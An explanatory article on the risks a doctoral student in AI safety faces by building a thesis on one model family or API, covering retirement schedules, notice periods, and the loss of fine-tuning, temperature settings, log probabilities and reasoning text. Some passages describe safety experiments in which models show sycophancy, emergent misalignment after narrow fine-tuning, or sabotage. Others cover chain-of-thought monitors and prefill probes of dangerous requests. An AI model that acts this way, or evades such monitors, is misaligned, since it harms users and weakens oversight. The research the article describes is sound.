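# The career risk of building a doctoral thesis on one AI model family or API

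## What a thesis depends on when it depends on one model

AI safety is the study of how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways, and how to prevent it. Much of its experimental work concerns large language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their developers usually then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Very few doctoral students can afford to build a model large enough to still interest researchers, so they work on models built by companies and non-profit groups. Many run most of their experiments on a single model because they have built up code, prompts and a sense of how it behaves.

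The problems with building a thesis on one model tend to appear late. The developer can withdraw the model in the third year of a five-year project, or forbid the kind of experiment the student runs. Reviewers can lose interest in an old system, or the finding can turn out to be a quirk of how one company trained one model. The harm depends on what kind of access the thesis needs and how much of the work is already finished.

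### Models, families and snapshots

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the code that uses them. Training sets the numbers. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe, usually in several sizes. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, comes in four sizes, the smallest of which runs on a laptop. Other families include Pythia, which the non-profit research group EleutherAI released in 2023, and Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. OpenAI currently recommends its "GPT-6 model family" to paying developers.

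GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3 have open weights, which means a student can download the trained parameters and run them on a university machine. The term covers any downloadable model, whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. OpenAI, for example, never released the text it trained GPT-2 on. For Pythia, unlike the other two, EleutherAI also published open checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved at many points during training.

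The GPT-6 models are closed, meaning that their weights stay on servers run by OpenAI or a partner, and a student never has her own copy. Her program sends text to a model and gets text back through an API (application programming interface), for a fee per request.

A closed model can also change while its name stays the same. This is why developers offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The undated name chat-latest instead points to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get, and OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026. A student who used that name before and after that update has data from two different systems, and nothing in her code shows it.

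Snapshots don't change, but they are eventually withdrawn. OpenAI classes every model as active, deprecated or shut down. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn on a stated date, and the model still works until then. Retirement is the withdrawal itself, after which requests fail. OpenAI calls this shutdown, and older wording in its *Deprecations* also uses "sunset". The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 became deprecated on 11 June 2026 and shuts down on 11 December. If its name gives its release date, its service life, the time from public release to retirement, will be about sixteen months.

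Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the equivalent list for the Claude models, uses nearly the same terms and calls the final state "retired". It also has a "legacy" state for models that no longer get updates and might be deprecated later, which gives a student an early warning but no date.

Nobody can retire an open-weight model in this sense, because a copy on the student's own disk keeps working after the developer stops maintaining the model. Licences and software support cause other problems, however.

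### Five kinds of access

AI safety theses differ widely in how much access they need to a model's internals, and a thesis's topic doesn't reliably predict how much. Two students who both study deception may need completely different things from a developer.

The least demanding experiments only require asking a model questions and recording its answers. A typical one measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The student collects a few hundred factual questions that the model answers correctly, mildly disagrees with each correct answer, and counts how often the model abandons it. Any model that produces text will do, but the student still depends on details of the service, such as temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Researchers often set it to zero to make runs nearly repeatable. Anthropic's Claude models from 4.7 onwards return an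 error when a request sets temperature to anything but the default, so a protocol that relies on zero temperature cannot be used with them.

Some experiments need output probabilities. A model writes in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could follow. A student of calibration tests whether these probabilities match how often the model is right. If a model puts 80 per cent on each of 200 answers, about 160 of them should be right, and a large gap shows overconfidence or underconfidence. With open weights, she can get the full list of probabilities. Some commercial services return probabilities for only a handful of the most likely tokens, and others return none.

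Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new data. In a typical safety experiment, the student fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples of subtly bad medical advice, then asks it about unrelated topics to see whether it behaves badly there too. She also fine-tunes a control copy on good advice so that she can separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra training. If the model has open weights, she can keep the fine-tuned versions as files, but the developer of a closed model does the training and keeps the results. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same schedule as their base model.

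Internal activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing text. Suppose a student wants to know whether a model represents the fact that it is giving a false answer. She records its activations while it answers truthfully and while it answers falsely as instructed, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, she has to alter the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the answers change. All this requires the weights, which commercial APIs usually don't provide. GPT-2 became a standard subject for such work largely because it is small enough to study with little compute.

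A student writing a thesis on training history runs one test on dozens of checkpoints from the same training run to find when a behaviour appears and whether it appears gradually or all at once. She needs open checkpoints from throughout training, which EleutherAI released for Pythia but OpenAI did not release for GPT-2, nor Meta for Llama 3.

A thesis that needs deeper access to a model has fewer substitutes to choose from. A sycophancy test can move to another company's model in an afternoon, whereas a study of training history can use only a few model families. But the deep kinds of access mostly come with files the student can keep, so the students who would find it hardest to switch are also the least likely to be forced to. The exception is fine-tuning a closed model, where the student puts a lot of work into one system and the result stays on someone else's server.

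### How long the model has to last

A doctorate in computer science is based on a dissertation. NCSES, the statistics office within the US National Science Foundation, defines a research doctorate as a degree that requires an "original intellectual contribution" in the form of a dissertation or its equivalent. A committee of academics reads the dissertation and questions the student about it in an oral examination called the defence.

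In machine learning, conference reviewers judge much of a student's work before the thesis committee examines it. Students submit papers to peer-reviewed conferences during the degree, and a common form of dissertation combines several of these papers with an introduction and a conclusion. The number of papers needed varies by department and supervisor, and is often set by custom rather than by rule. Conference reviewers see one paper, usually without the author's name, and decide whether the field needs it now. The committee knows the student and can accept a sound chapter that a conference rejected.

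In the academic year 2024, 1,772 people received computer science doctorates in the United States. Their median time to the degree was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from the start of any graduate school, according to NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. NCSES counts the 5.7 years from entry to a master's degree if the student took it at the same university in the same field, or if the doctorate required it.

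The median time to a doctorate has been stable. For the broader field of computer and information sciences, NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate* gives 5.7 years in 2014, 5.8 in 2019 and 5.6 in 2024. These figures group fields slightly differently from the 2024 figure above. Both sets cover only people who finished, so they exclude any student who gave up after losing her model.

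German doctorates are shorter, probably because students normally start with a master's degree. The DFG, Germany's main public funder of research, analysed 2,710 doctorates that members of its funded research networks completed in 2018. The median doctorate took 51 months, a little over four years, and only 18 per cent of the students finished within three and a half years. These figures are not specific to computer science, and students outside well-funded networks may well take longer.

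A student who took 5.7 years to finish a doctorate and graduated in the American academic year 2024 had started by the autumn of 2018, before OpenAI released GPT-2. Every model named in this section came out after that student enrolled. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models around a year after their release, and a median doctorate takes several times that long.

That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because few students need the same closed model for the whole doctorate. They need it to remain available while they work on a chapter, from the first pilot run to the last experiment a reviewer requests, which for many projects takes perhaps a year or two. That is still uncomfortably close to the sixteen-month service life, particularly for a student who starts using a model when it is already six months old.

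### Four ways to lose

"Losing the model" can mean four different things to a student, and they do not always come together.

A doctoral student may be unable to rerun an experiment. This matters when she finds a bug in her scoring code, when an examiner asks for more trials, or when another group reports the opposite result and she wants to check her own.

After a model is retired, a student's old results stand, but she may be unable to add a condition or build the next chapter on the same system. Anthropic acknowledges, in its list of the downsides of retirement, that researchers lose models for "ongoing and comparative studies". A student who wants to show that a new generation of models is safer than the previous one needs the older models as a baseline. She also needs them to answer questions that nobody had thought of while they were available.

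A doctoral student may be unable to publish even if her experiment runs and her analysis is correct, because reviewers may consider the model too old to be informative or the terms of use may forbid what she did.

Finally, the student may be unable to claim that her result holds generally. Even with a published paper and a working model, she may have to write "in Llama 3" where she had hoped to write "in language models".

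A student who works on GPT-2 can rerun and extend her experiments for as long as she likes, but she will have trouble publishing them and showing that her findings apply to other models. A student who published a paper last spring on closed snapshots from several companies may have the opposite problem. Her paper is already out and its claim is broad, but she can't repeat any of the experiments once those snapshots are gone. Advice that treats dependence as a single risk would mislead at least one of them.

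### Why half-finished chapters are more exposed

A finished paper depends very little on the model it describes. The outputs exist and the reviewers have accepted the argument. If the student kept every prompt and reply, she can score them again by a different method without querying the model. If the model is retired, she can't collect new data from it, which hurts if somebody challenges the result, but the paper stays on her record.

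A half-finished chapter is different because its experiments have to be compared with one another. Say a student plans to test six versions of a safety instruction on one snapshot and has tested four when the snapshot retires. If she tests the last two on the replacement model, she can't compare them with the first four, since any difference might come from the model rather than the instruction. She can either cut the chapter to four versions or test all six on the new model. Retesting means six more runs instead of two, plus time to adjust her prompts to a system that behaves differently. The effect she was studying may also not appear in the new model, which would leave the chapter without a subject.

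The worst time for a model to be retired is probably between a paper's submission and its acceptance. The student thinks she has finished, and may have moved on to her next project, when a reviewer asks for one more control. She could run it in a day on a model she had downloaded, but she can't run it on one that has been retired.

### Capability claims and mechanism claims

How fast a result becomes outdated depends on the kind of claim. A capability claim describes how well AI systems can do something at a given date. For example, a chapter might report that the best models available one spring complete 12 per cent of a set of simulated break-ins to a company network. That stays true of those models, but almost all readers want to know what AI systems can do now, and each new release makes the number a worse guide to that.

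A mechanism claim concerns how or why a model produces a behaviour. A chapter might argue that Llama 3 refuses dangerous requests by way of a single direction in its activations, and support this by showing that the refusals stop when that direction is removed. The release of a stronger model next month does not weaken that argument. A critic could still question whether other model families refuse in the same way, but the student could have been asked that on the day she finished.

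Roughly, capability claims have trouble with publication and mechanism claims with generality. A lot of safety work mixes the two, sometimes without saying so. For example, a chapter on monitoring might use a weak model to read a stronger model's written reasoning and flag planned sabotage. The student may describe this as a finding about how oversight works, but the method depends on the stronger model being unable to plan sabotage without writing it down, which is a capability claim. A later model could falsify that claim even if her experiment was sound.

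## When a closed model is retired before the thesis is finished

Developers rarely withdraw a closed model without warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic both promise a minimum period of notice. They set that period with businesses in mind, which mostly want a newer model anyway and need time to test it. A student in the middle of a chapter wants the old model, and she has only until the notice period ends to finish her work with it.

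### From notice to failed request

A retirement starts with an email and a new entry in the AI company's public list of deprecations. A developer copied OpenAI's April 2026 email into a forum thread called *Deprecation notice* (2026). OpenAI gave its reasons in half a sentence (better reliability and a simpler choice of models), then listed the models it would shut down on each date.

Some of the people affected may never get the email announcing a model's retirement. OpenAI writes to customers who are "actively using" the model, and Anthropic to those with "active deployments". A student who submitted a paper in May and is waiting for reviews may not have sent the model a request for weeks. If her research group shares one account, the email may go to whoever opened the account. She can check OpenAI's shutdown dates with a few lines of code, because its API returns a list of models with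 a field for the date.

After the shutdown on 11 December 2026, any program that requests GPT-5 or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, will get an error. The undated names will fail along with the dated snapshots, according to TecAdmin's migration guide for programmers, *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

From 1 December 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of returning an error, and charges the newer model's prices (TecAdmin, *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026*, 2026). This suits a company that wants its app to keep running, but a student halfway through an experiment could collect the second half of her data from another model without knowing it.

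Press reports can also mislead students, because OpenAI retires models from ChatGPT and from the API at different times. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept them available through the API. Students using the API had another eight to eleven months with those models, so a model's removal from ChatGPT may be a useful early warning. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December, and that OpenAI says it will generally retire ChatGPT models that are "two generations back" to free computing power. If the same gap held, API access to GPT-5.6 would end in the second half of 2027. Four models are weak evidence of a pattern, though, and OpenAI has not announced a date for ending API access.

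### Promised notice and actual notice

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as those tuned for chat or for writing code. Preview models, which have "preview" in their names, may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice for every publicly released model.

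Anthropic used to give much more notice than its minimum. In January 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3 six months, and that June it gave users of Claude Opus 3 slightly longer. Each of its six notices since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days, so a student planning today should assume two months.

OpenAI kept to six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3 but gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a post on a technology blog, points out the discrepancy and adds that OpenAI's entry contains no explanation.

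None of OpenAI's published exceptions seems to apply. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are general models and don't resemble any of OpenAI's examples of specialised variants, and OpenAI mentioned no safety or compliance concern. The six-month rule was on OpenAI's page by early June, so OpenAI did not introduce it after deciding on the date. In April OpenAI had given six months' notice for the oldest GPT-4o snapshot and for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family. Two weeks before the October announcement, it gave six months for GPT-5.1. On 30 October somebody complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", and nobody had replied by mid-November. OpenAI may have wanted the computing power back, but that is a guess. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice, but a student can more safely count on three.

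Preview models are a much worse basis for a chapter. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview at the end of February 2025, announced its withdrawal on 14 April and switched it off on 14 July. A student who chose it that spring as the strongest model available would have had less than five months to use it.

### How long models last

The table gives service lives for eight models that students might well have chosen. The notice and retirement dates come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published lists.

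| Model | Public release | Notice | Retirement | Length of notice | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 61 days | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 14 months |
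| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 20 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 29 months |

The date in a snapshot's name is usually, but not always, its release date. Anthropic's name for Opus 4 contains 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, and its name for Opus 4.5 contains 1 November, more than three weeks before that model's launch. GPT-4o had three text snapshots. Those from May and August 2024 lasted 29 months, while the one from November 2024 will have lasted 26.

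OpenAI's newer models have had shorter service lives than its older ones. The June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot ran for 40 months, until October 2026. GPT-5.1 will run for between 16 and 17 months, and the small GPT-5.4 nano for just over 12. A student who chose GPT-5 in 2025 expecting it to last as long as GPT-4 would have been badly wrong. This comparison may exaggerate the trend because it includes only models with a known shutdown date. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 still have no shutdown date, and any of them could outlast GPT-5.

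Anthropic's retirements are easier to predict than OpenAI's. For each active model, Anthropic publishes a tentative earliest retirement date, about a year after release. It retired Opus 4.1 on the date given in an older copy of its list, Opus 4 a month after its date and Sonnet 4.5 two months after its date. Opus 4.5 will also be retired about two months after its date. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, passed its earliest date in October 2026 and was still active in late November. OpenAI publishes no such dates, so a student who picks one of its active models knows only that OpenAI has not yet announced its retirement.

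The median American computer science doctorate, at 5.7 years, would hold about four service lives as long as GPT-5's, or nearly six as long as Opus 4.1's. Even GPT-4o's would fit in more than twice. A single chapter is the better comparison. Suppose it needs N months of access, and a student is equally likely to begin at any point in a service life of L months. If L is longer than N, her chance of finishing before the retirement is

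(L − N) / L.

For a twelve-month chapter, that comes to 14 per cent with Sonnet 4.5, 25 per cent with GPT-5, 43 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 59 per cent with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Real students do better because they tend to choose new models. A student who started on GPT-5 the day it came out would have had four months to spare, about as long as a conference takes to review a paper.

### A paper that meets the GPT-5 shutdown

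Suppose a student begins a study of sycophancy in November 2025 on the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The model is three months old and OpenAI has announced no plans to retire it. She asks it 500 factual questions that it normally answers correctly. After each answer, a simulated user disagrees and claims to be a layman, a student, a professional or a famous expert. She runs each pairing of question and persona ten times, for a total of 20,000 conversations, and finds that GPT-5 changes its answer far more often when the user claims to be a famous expert.

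She submits the paper in early May 2026. On 11 June OpenAI announces that it will shut down GPT-5 in six months. She is working on another chapter and does not see the notice.

The conference rejects the paper on 24 September. The reviewers like the question but want a control in which the user says only "Are you sure?", without disagreeing. The request is fair, because GPT-5 might change some of its answers whenever anyone asks again, and the original design can't separate that from deference to the user. The control needs 5,000 more conversations, which she could run in a day.

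She has eleven weeks to do the revision, but she is teaching that term and leaves it for the Christmas break. In the third week of December she runs her script and every request fails.

She could resubmit without the control, explain why, and hope the next reviewers are sympathetic. Or she could repeat the whole study, all 25,000 conversations, on GPT-6.2 Sol, the model OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-5. At the prices TecAdmin lists, and assuming about 500 tokens of input and 800 of output per conversation, this would cost only about $225, some $10 more than on GPT-5. But she would also have to check that her scoring still works on the new model's replies, and she may be unable to match her old settings, since GPT-6.2 Sol lacks the lowest level of reasoning effort that GPT-5 offered. GPT-6.2 Sol also may not defer to famous experts at all. In that case she could still write a paper about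 the difference between the two models, but the GPT-5 half would lack the control that the reviewers wanted.

Switching models as soon as she saw the retirement notice would have solved the student's problem only temporarily. In early August, OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves ChatGPT before Christmas. The recommendation had changed to GPT-6.1 Sol by 18 November and to GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December.

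If she had run the control in October, she could have resubmitted in January with a stronger paper. But the next reviews would arrive in the spring of 2027, and those reviewers might ask for something else. So the most useful thing she can do between a notice and a shutdown is run the controls that nobody has requested yet. Five extra conditions would cost her about $215 on GPT-5 and take perhaps a week. She would need to save every reply and would never use most of the results, but she couldn't run the conditions after the shutdown.

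### Retirement in the published literature

Researchers have not counted how many theses model retirements have delayed. The closest large study is a medical one, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the PubMed database for research articles from 2022 onwards that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They used a language model to extract the names from the abstracts, and two people checked a sample of 50 and found the extraction about 96 per cent accurate. The team then looked up release and retirement dates for the 50 most common models, which left 8,931 mentions of a model in 5,242 papers.

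In 41.6 per cent of those mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Where there was a retirement date, the median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days, about a year and a half.

The 41.6 per cent is probably too low. Wolfrath and colleagues consulted the developers' lists in July 2026, when GPT-4o had no retirement date, so none of its 1,318 mentions counted. OpenAI has since set the date for January 2027, which puts every GPT-4o paper published after mid-January 2025 inside the two-year window. Counting all 1,318 mentions would raise the share to 56 per cent, but some come from older papers, so the true figure lies between 41.6 and 56 per cent. The denominator also includes open-weight models, which have no retirement date. Among commercial models with trackable versions, the original count gives 54 per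 cent. Wolfrath and colleagues did their own extraction with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so their study also relies on a model that is due to be retired.

These numbers mostly concern finished papers, whose authors lose little when the model is retired. A doctoral student's situation is closer to the 256 mentions of a model that had already been retired at publication. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accounts for 57 of them, a third of all the papers that cited it, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for 43. Some of those authors may have had their papers accepted before the retirement and were only waiting for the journal to publish them. Others must have gone through their last round of review unable to run anything new on the model. The study doesn't count how many were in each group, and it leaves out papers that authors abandoned. Medical journals may also be slower than machine learning conferences,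 so the share of mentions published after retirement would probably be lower in AI safety.

Retirement is only one reason why published experiments fail to run again, and it may not be the main one. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, looked at 85 articles on language models from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and only 18 of the 69 appeared to come with complete code and data. When the team tried to repeat those 18, they found that 13 had materials too incomplete to use. They packaged the other five to run on any machine, ran them repeatedly, and checked whether the published result fell within the range that covered 95 per cent of their estimates. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, and only two seemed partly reproducible.

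The thirteen failed because files were missing or unusable, which would have stopped the team even if OpenAI had kept every model. For the five that ran, a change in the model is one possible explanation, along with the randomness of the replies, differences in software, and luck in the original result. "None of 18" is therefore not a measure of the damage that retirement does.

But Angermeir and colleagues were trying to repeat other people's work. A student who returns to her own experiment has the code and data and remembers how they fit together. Most of what stopped the team would not stop her, so the missing model matters more to her than it did to them.

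### What survives a retirement

In March 2023, OpenAI announced on a Monday that it would end access to Codex that Thursday. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write computer code, which OpenAI had offered free as a limited beta since 2021. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article published that week in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts and called this a likely undercount. The article also warned that if a newer model gives different numbers, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

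OpenAI first defended retiring Codex. A spokesman said that it had been a free, limited beta from the start and was not one of the company's "actual widely available models". After more criticism, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "we will continue to support it for researchers!", as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported. But researchers had to apply through a form, and OpenAI chose whom to admit and offered access for a limited, unspecified period.

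The situation has improved since then. AI Snake Oil warned that OpenAI kept its dated snapshots for only three months, but the first GPT-4 snapshot, from March 2023, ran until March 2026. OpenAI also now publishes minimum notice periods. But a model in Codex's position would probably be a preview today, and two weeks' notice, like three days, would be too little to save a chapter. The reversal also followed a public outcry about a model that a whole field was using, and a single student whose snapshot is retired on schedule can't count on a similar outcry.

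OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for them. They have to ask the sales team. OpenAI's deprecations page lists no price, and probably few doctoral budgets could cover it.

A student can more realistically hope that another company's cloud service will still offer the model. Anthropic notes that Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as Google does for the version it manages, so a model may last longer there or be retired sooner. According to an answer on the help forum Microsoft Learn, Microsoft set 31 March 2026 as the end for standard deployments of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot and 1 October for other kinds, both earlier than OpenAI's own date. A forum answer is weak evidence, so a student should look up the date for her exact type of deployment.

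Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models, and hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". This doesn't give a student a model she can run now, but because the weights still exist, Anthropic could one day let somebody check her results. She can't plan her thesis around that, because Anthropic hasn't given a date.

Claude Opus 3 is the one partial exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes it as the first Anthropic model to go through a full retirement process. Anthropic normally keeps a retired model's weights but closes public access. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported after the retirement that Anthropic had left Opus 3 open to paying users. A student can therefore probably still talk to it, though she should check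 before planning around it. A chat window would be enough for a few follow-up questions but is poorly suited to running 5,000 conversations. Anthropic also adds its own instructions to chats in its app, so the replies may not match the ones she collected through the API. If she needs Opus 3 through the API, she would probably have to ask Anthropic for an exception.

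## When the model stays but its permitted uses change

A developer can keep a model running but withdraw a feature a student was using, such as the ability to train it further or adjust how random its replies are. The student keeps her published results and saved data. But she may not discover the change until a reviewer asks for another control experiment and the service rejects her attempt to run it, even though the model still answers ordinary questions.

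### Fine-tuning

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, in which customers upload data and start the training themselves. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it barred those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer can start a new training job.

OpenAI gave existing users eight months' warning of the last step but gave newcomers none, because the first restriction took effect the day it wrote to developers. The July restriction could also affect experienced users. A student who finished her fine-tuning in April and spent May and June writing it up may have sent no requests then, although a single query to one of her old models would apparently have kept her eligible.

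OpenAI was still expanding the service exactly a year before the first restriction. Its *Changelog* records the launch, on 7 May 2025, of reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model on scores for its answers instead of on example answers. A student who chose her method that summer had little reason to expect the closure.

Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on 14 January 2027, along with their base models, eight days after the last step in ending new fine-tuning. Suppose a student has run the medical-advice experiment on GPT-4.1, with one copy trained on bad advice and one on good. A reviewer might reasonably ask for a third copy, trained on bad advice labelled as bad, to test whether the concealment matters. From 6 January she can still question her two copies but can't make the third, and after the 14th she can't question any of them. Research on emergent misalignment,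 the broad misbehaviour that can follow such narrow training, began with fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, so probably nobody outside OpenAI will be able to extend that experiment on its original model.

Anthropic is not a substitute. Its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) states that the company offers no fine-tuning through its own API. It points instead to a fine-tuning preview on Amazon's Bedrock for Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model that Anthropic has since retired from its own service.

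### Temperature and other sampling settings

The model gives every possible next token *i* a score z_i, and the service converts these scores into probabilities at a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. As T falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. Two related settings exclude unlikely tokens. The setting top_k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

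Anthropic has withdrawn these settings gradually. When Claude Opus 4.1 launched in August 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* said that customers could set temperature or top_p but not both. In April 2026, Anthropic banned changing these settings at all, from Claude 4.7 onwards. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, any request under version 2026-10-21 that includes temperature, top_p or top_k now returns an error on every Claude model, including older ones that used to accept them.

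An API version is a date that a program sends with each request to tell the service which rules to apply. Anthropic promises to preserve the existing settings of each version, so a student who keeps the previous one, 2023-06-01, can still use zero temperature on Claude models older than 4.7. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the programming libraries released on 21 October send the new version by default, so a routine software update can break a working script. She should keep the library version fixed as well as the model name. Even then, the newest Claude models that accept zero temperature are Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic guarantees them only until February 2027.

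OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. This is worse than an error message, because a student's script would run normally and her records would show "temperature 0" even though the replies came from the default setting.

Losing zero temperature changes what an experiment measures. Take a simplified sycophancy test in which the model answers a disagreeing user with one token, "yes" or "no", and the token that gives in has a 40 per cent probability on every question. At zero temperature the model always picks the likelier token, so it never gives in and scores 0 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it scores about 40 per cent. A student therefore can't compare a zero-temperature score for Opus 4.6 with a temperature-1 score for Opus 5.5 and call the difference a change in sycophancy. She has to rerun the older model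 at its default setting before Anthropic retires it.

The number of extra replies she needs depends on the claim. With 500 questions and one reply to each, the standard error of that 40 per cent is about two percentage points, good enough for most papers. But if she wants to say which questions make the model give in, she needs a rate for each one. Ten replies per question give a standard error of 15 points. A hundred replies reduce it to five, but require 50,000 conversations.

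Anthropic recommends "prompting to guide model behavior" as a replacement. This may help a company make its chatbot sound consistent, but it is a poor fix for an experiment because telling the model to answer consistently could itself change how readily it gives in. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a thread on the Devtalk forum, a developer asked how to replace zero temperature and complained that the change came without a deprecation period.

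### Output probabilities

Students can't directly study the calibration of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, from its token probabilities. OpenAI released it in September 2026 without support for custom temperature or log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens). GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, and Astra has no such setting. OpenAI says the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra does let users switch reasoning off, so it may be a better candidate, but a student should send it a test request before designing a chapter around it.

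Without log probabilities, she can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the true probability of an answer is p, the standard error after n replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). To measure an 80 per cent probability with a standard error of two points, she needs 400 replies instead of one, or 400,000 requests for 1,000 questions. Rare answers need even more. If a model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts, she needs about 10,000 samples to expect to see it once, whereas a full list of probabilities can show the probability of its first token in a single request.

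Reasoning models would have complicated this work anyway. They write intermediate text before answering, so the probability of the final answer reflects only the model's confidence after one particular line of reasoning. Another run might reach a different answer with equal confidence. Repeated sampling is often a better measure for such models, but it costs much more.

### Reasoning text and edited conversations

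Many safety researchers read a model's reasoning to see whether it plans something harmful or admits what influenced its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer at most summaries of this reasoning. In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it shows users only summaries "for safety". *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, another OpenAI guide, says the company's hosted models won't return the full text "for the time being". OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do return the full text.

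Even access to reasoning summaries can be conditional. According to one answer in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, organisations must verify their identity to get summaries from GPT-5 models, and some summaries still come back empty. Anthropic omits the reasoning of its newest small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, unless the student requests a summary. A summary is a weak basis for a claim about hidden plans because it may leave out the one sentence that matters. If a student finds no mention of sabotage in 1,000 summaries, she has weaker evidence than if she had found none in 1,000 full texts.

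She might try asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer. Such requests presumably fall under "reasoning_extraction", a category of refusals that Anthropic has charged for since 24 September. It also charges for refusals in the "frontier_llm" category, a name that could describe much AI safety research, although Anthropic says it measures few false positives in either category.

In some experiments, the student edits the conversation to see how the model responds. A common method is prefill, in which the student writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help with a dangerous request, and checks whether the model continues. Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request includes a prefill. Claude Fable 5.2, a larger model, rejects a request if the student has edited an earlier message but kept the reasoning that came after it, which blocks a natural test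 of whether the reasoning depends on what the user said.

Reasoning produced by Claude Sonnet 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If another research group continues a student's saved conversations from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning before the model sees it and still returns a normal reply. The group could then report a failed replication even though it ran a different experiment.

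A developer's safety monitoring can also interfere with a safety experiment. OpenAI checks some of GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent for signs of misalignment, and a check can stop a conversation for review. Suppose a student runs 1,000 trials of a task that tempts the model to commit sabotage. It does so in 30, and monitoring stops another 50. The sabotage rate is then between 3 and 8 per cent. She can't narrow that range by assuming the stopped trials resembled the rest, because the monitor probably stopped them for looking suspicious.

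### Changes behind a fixed name

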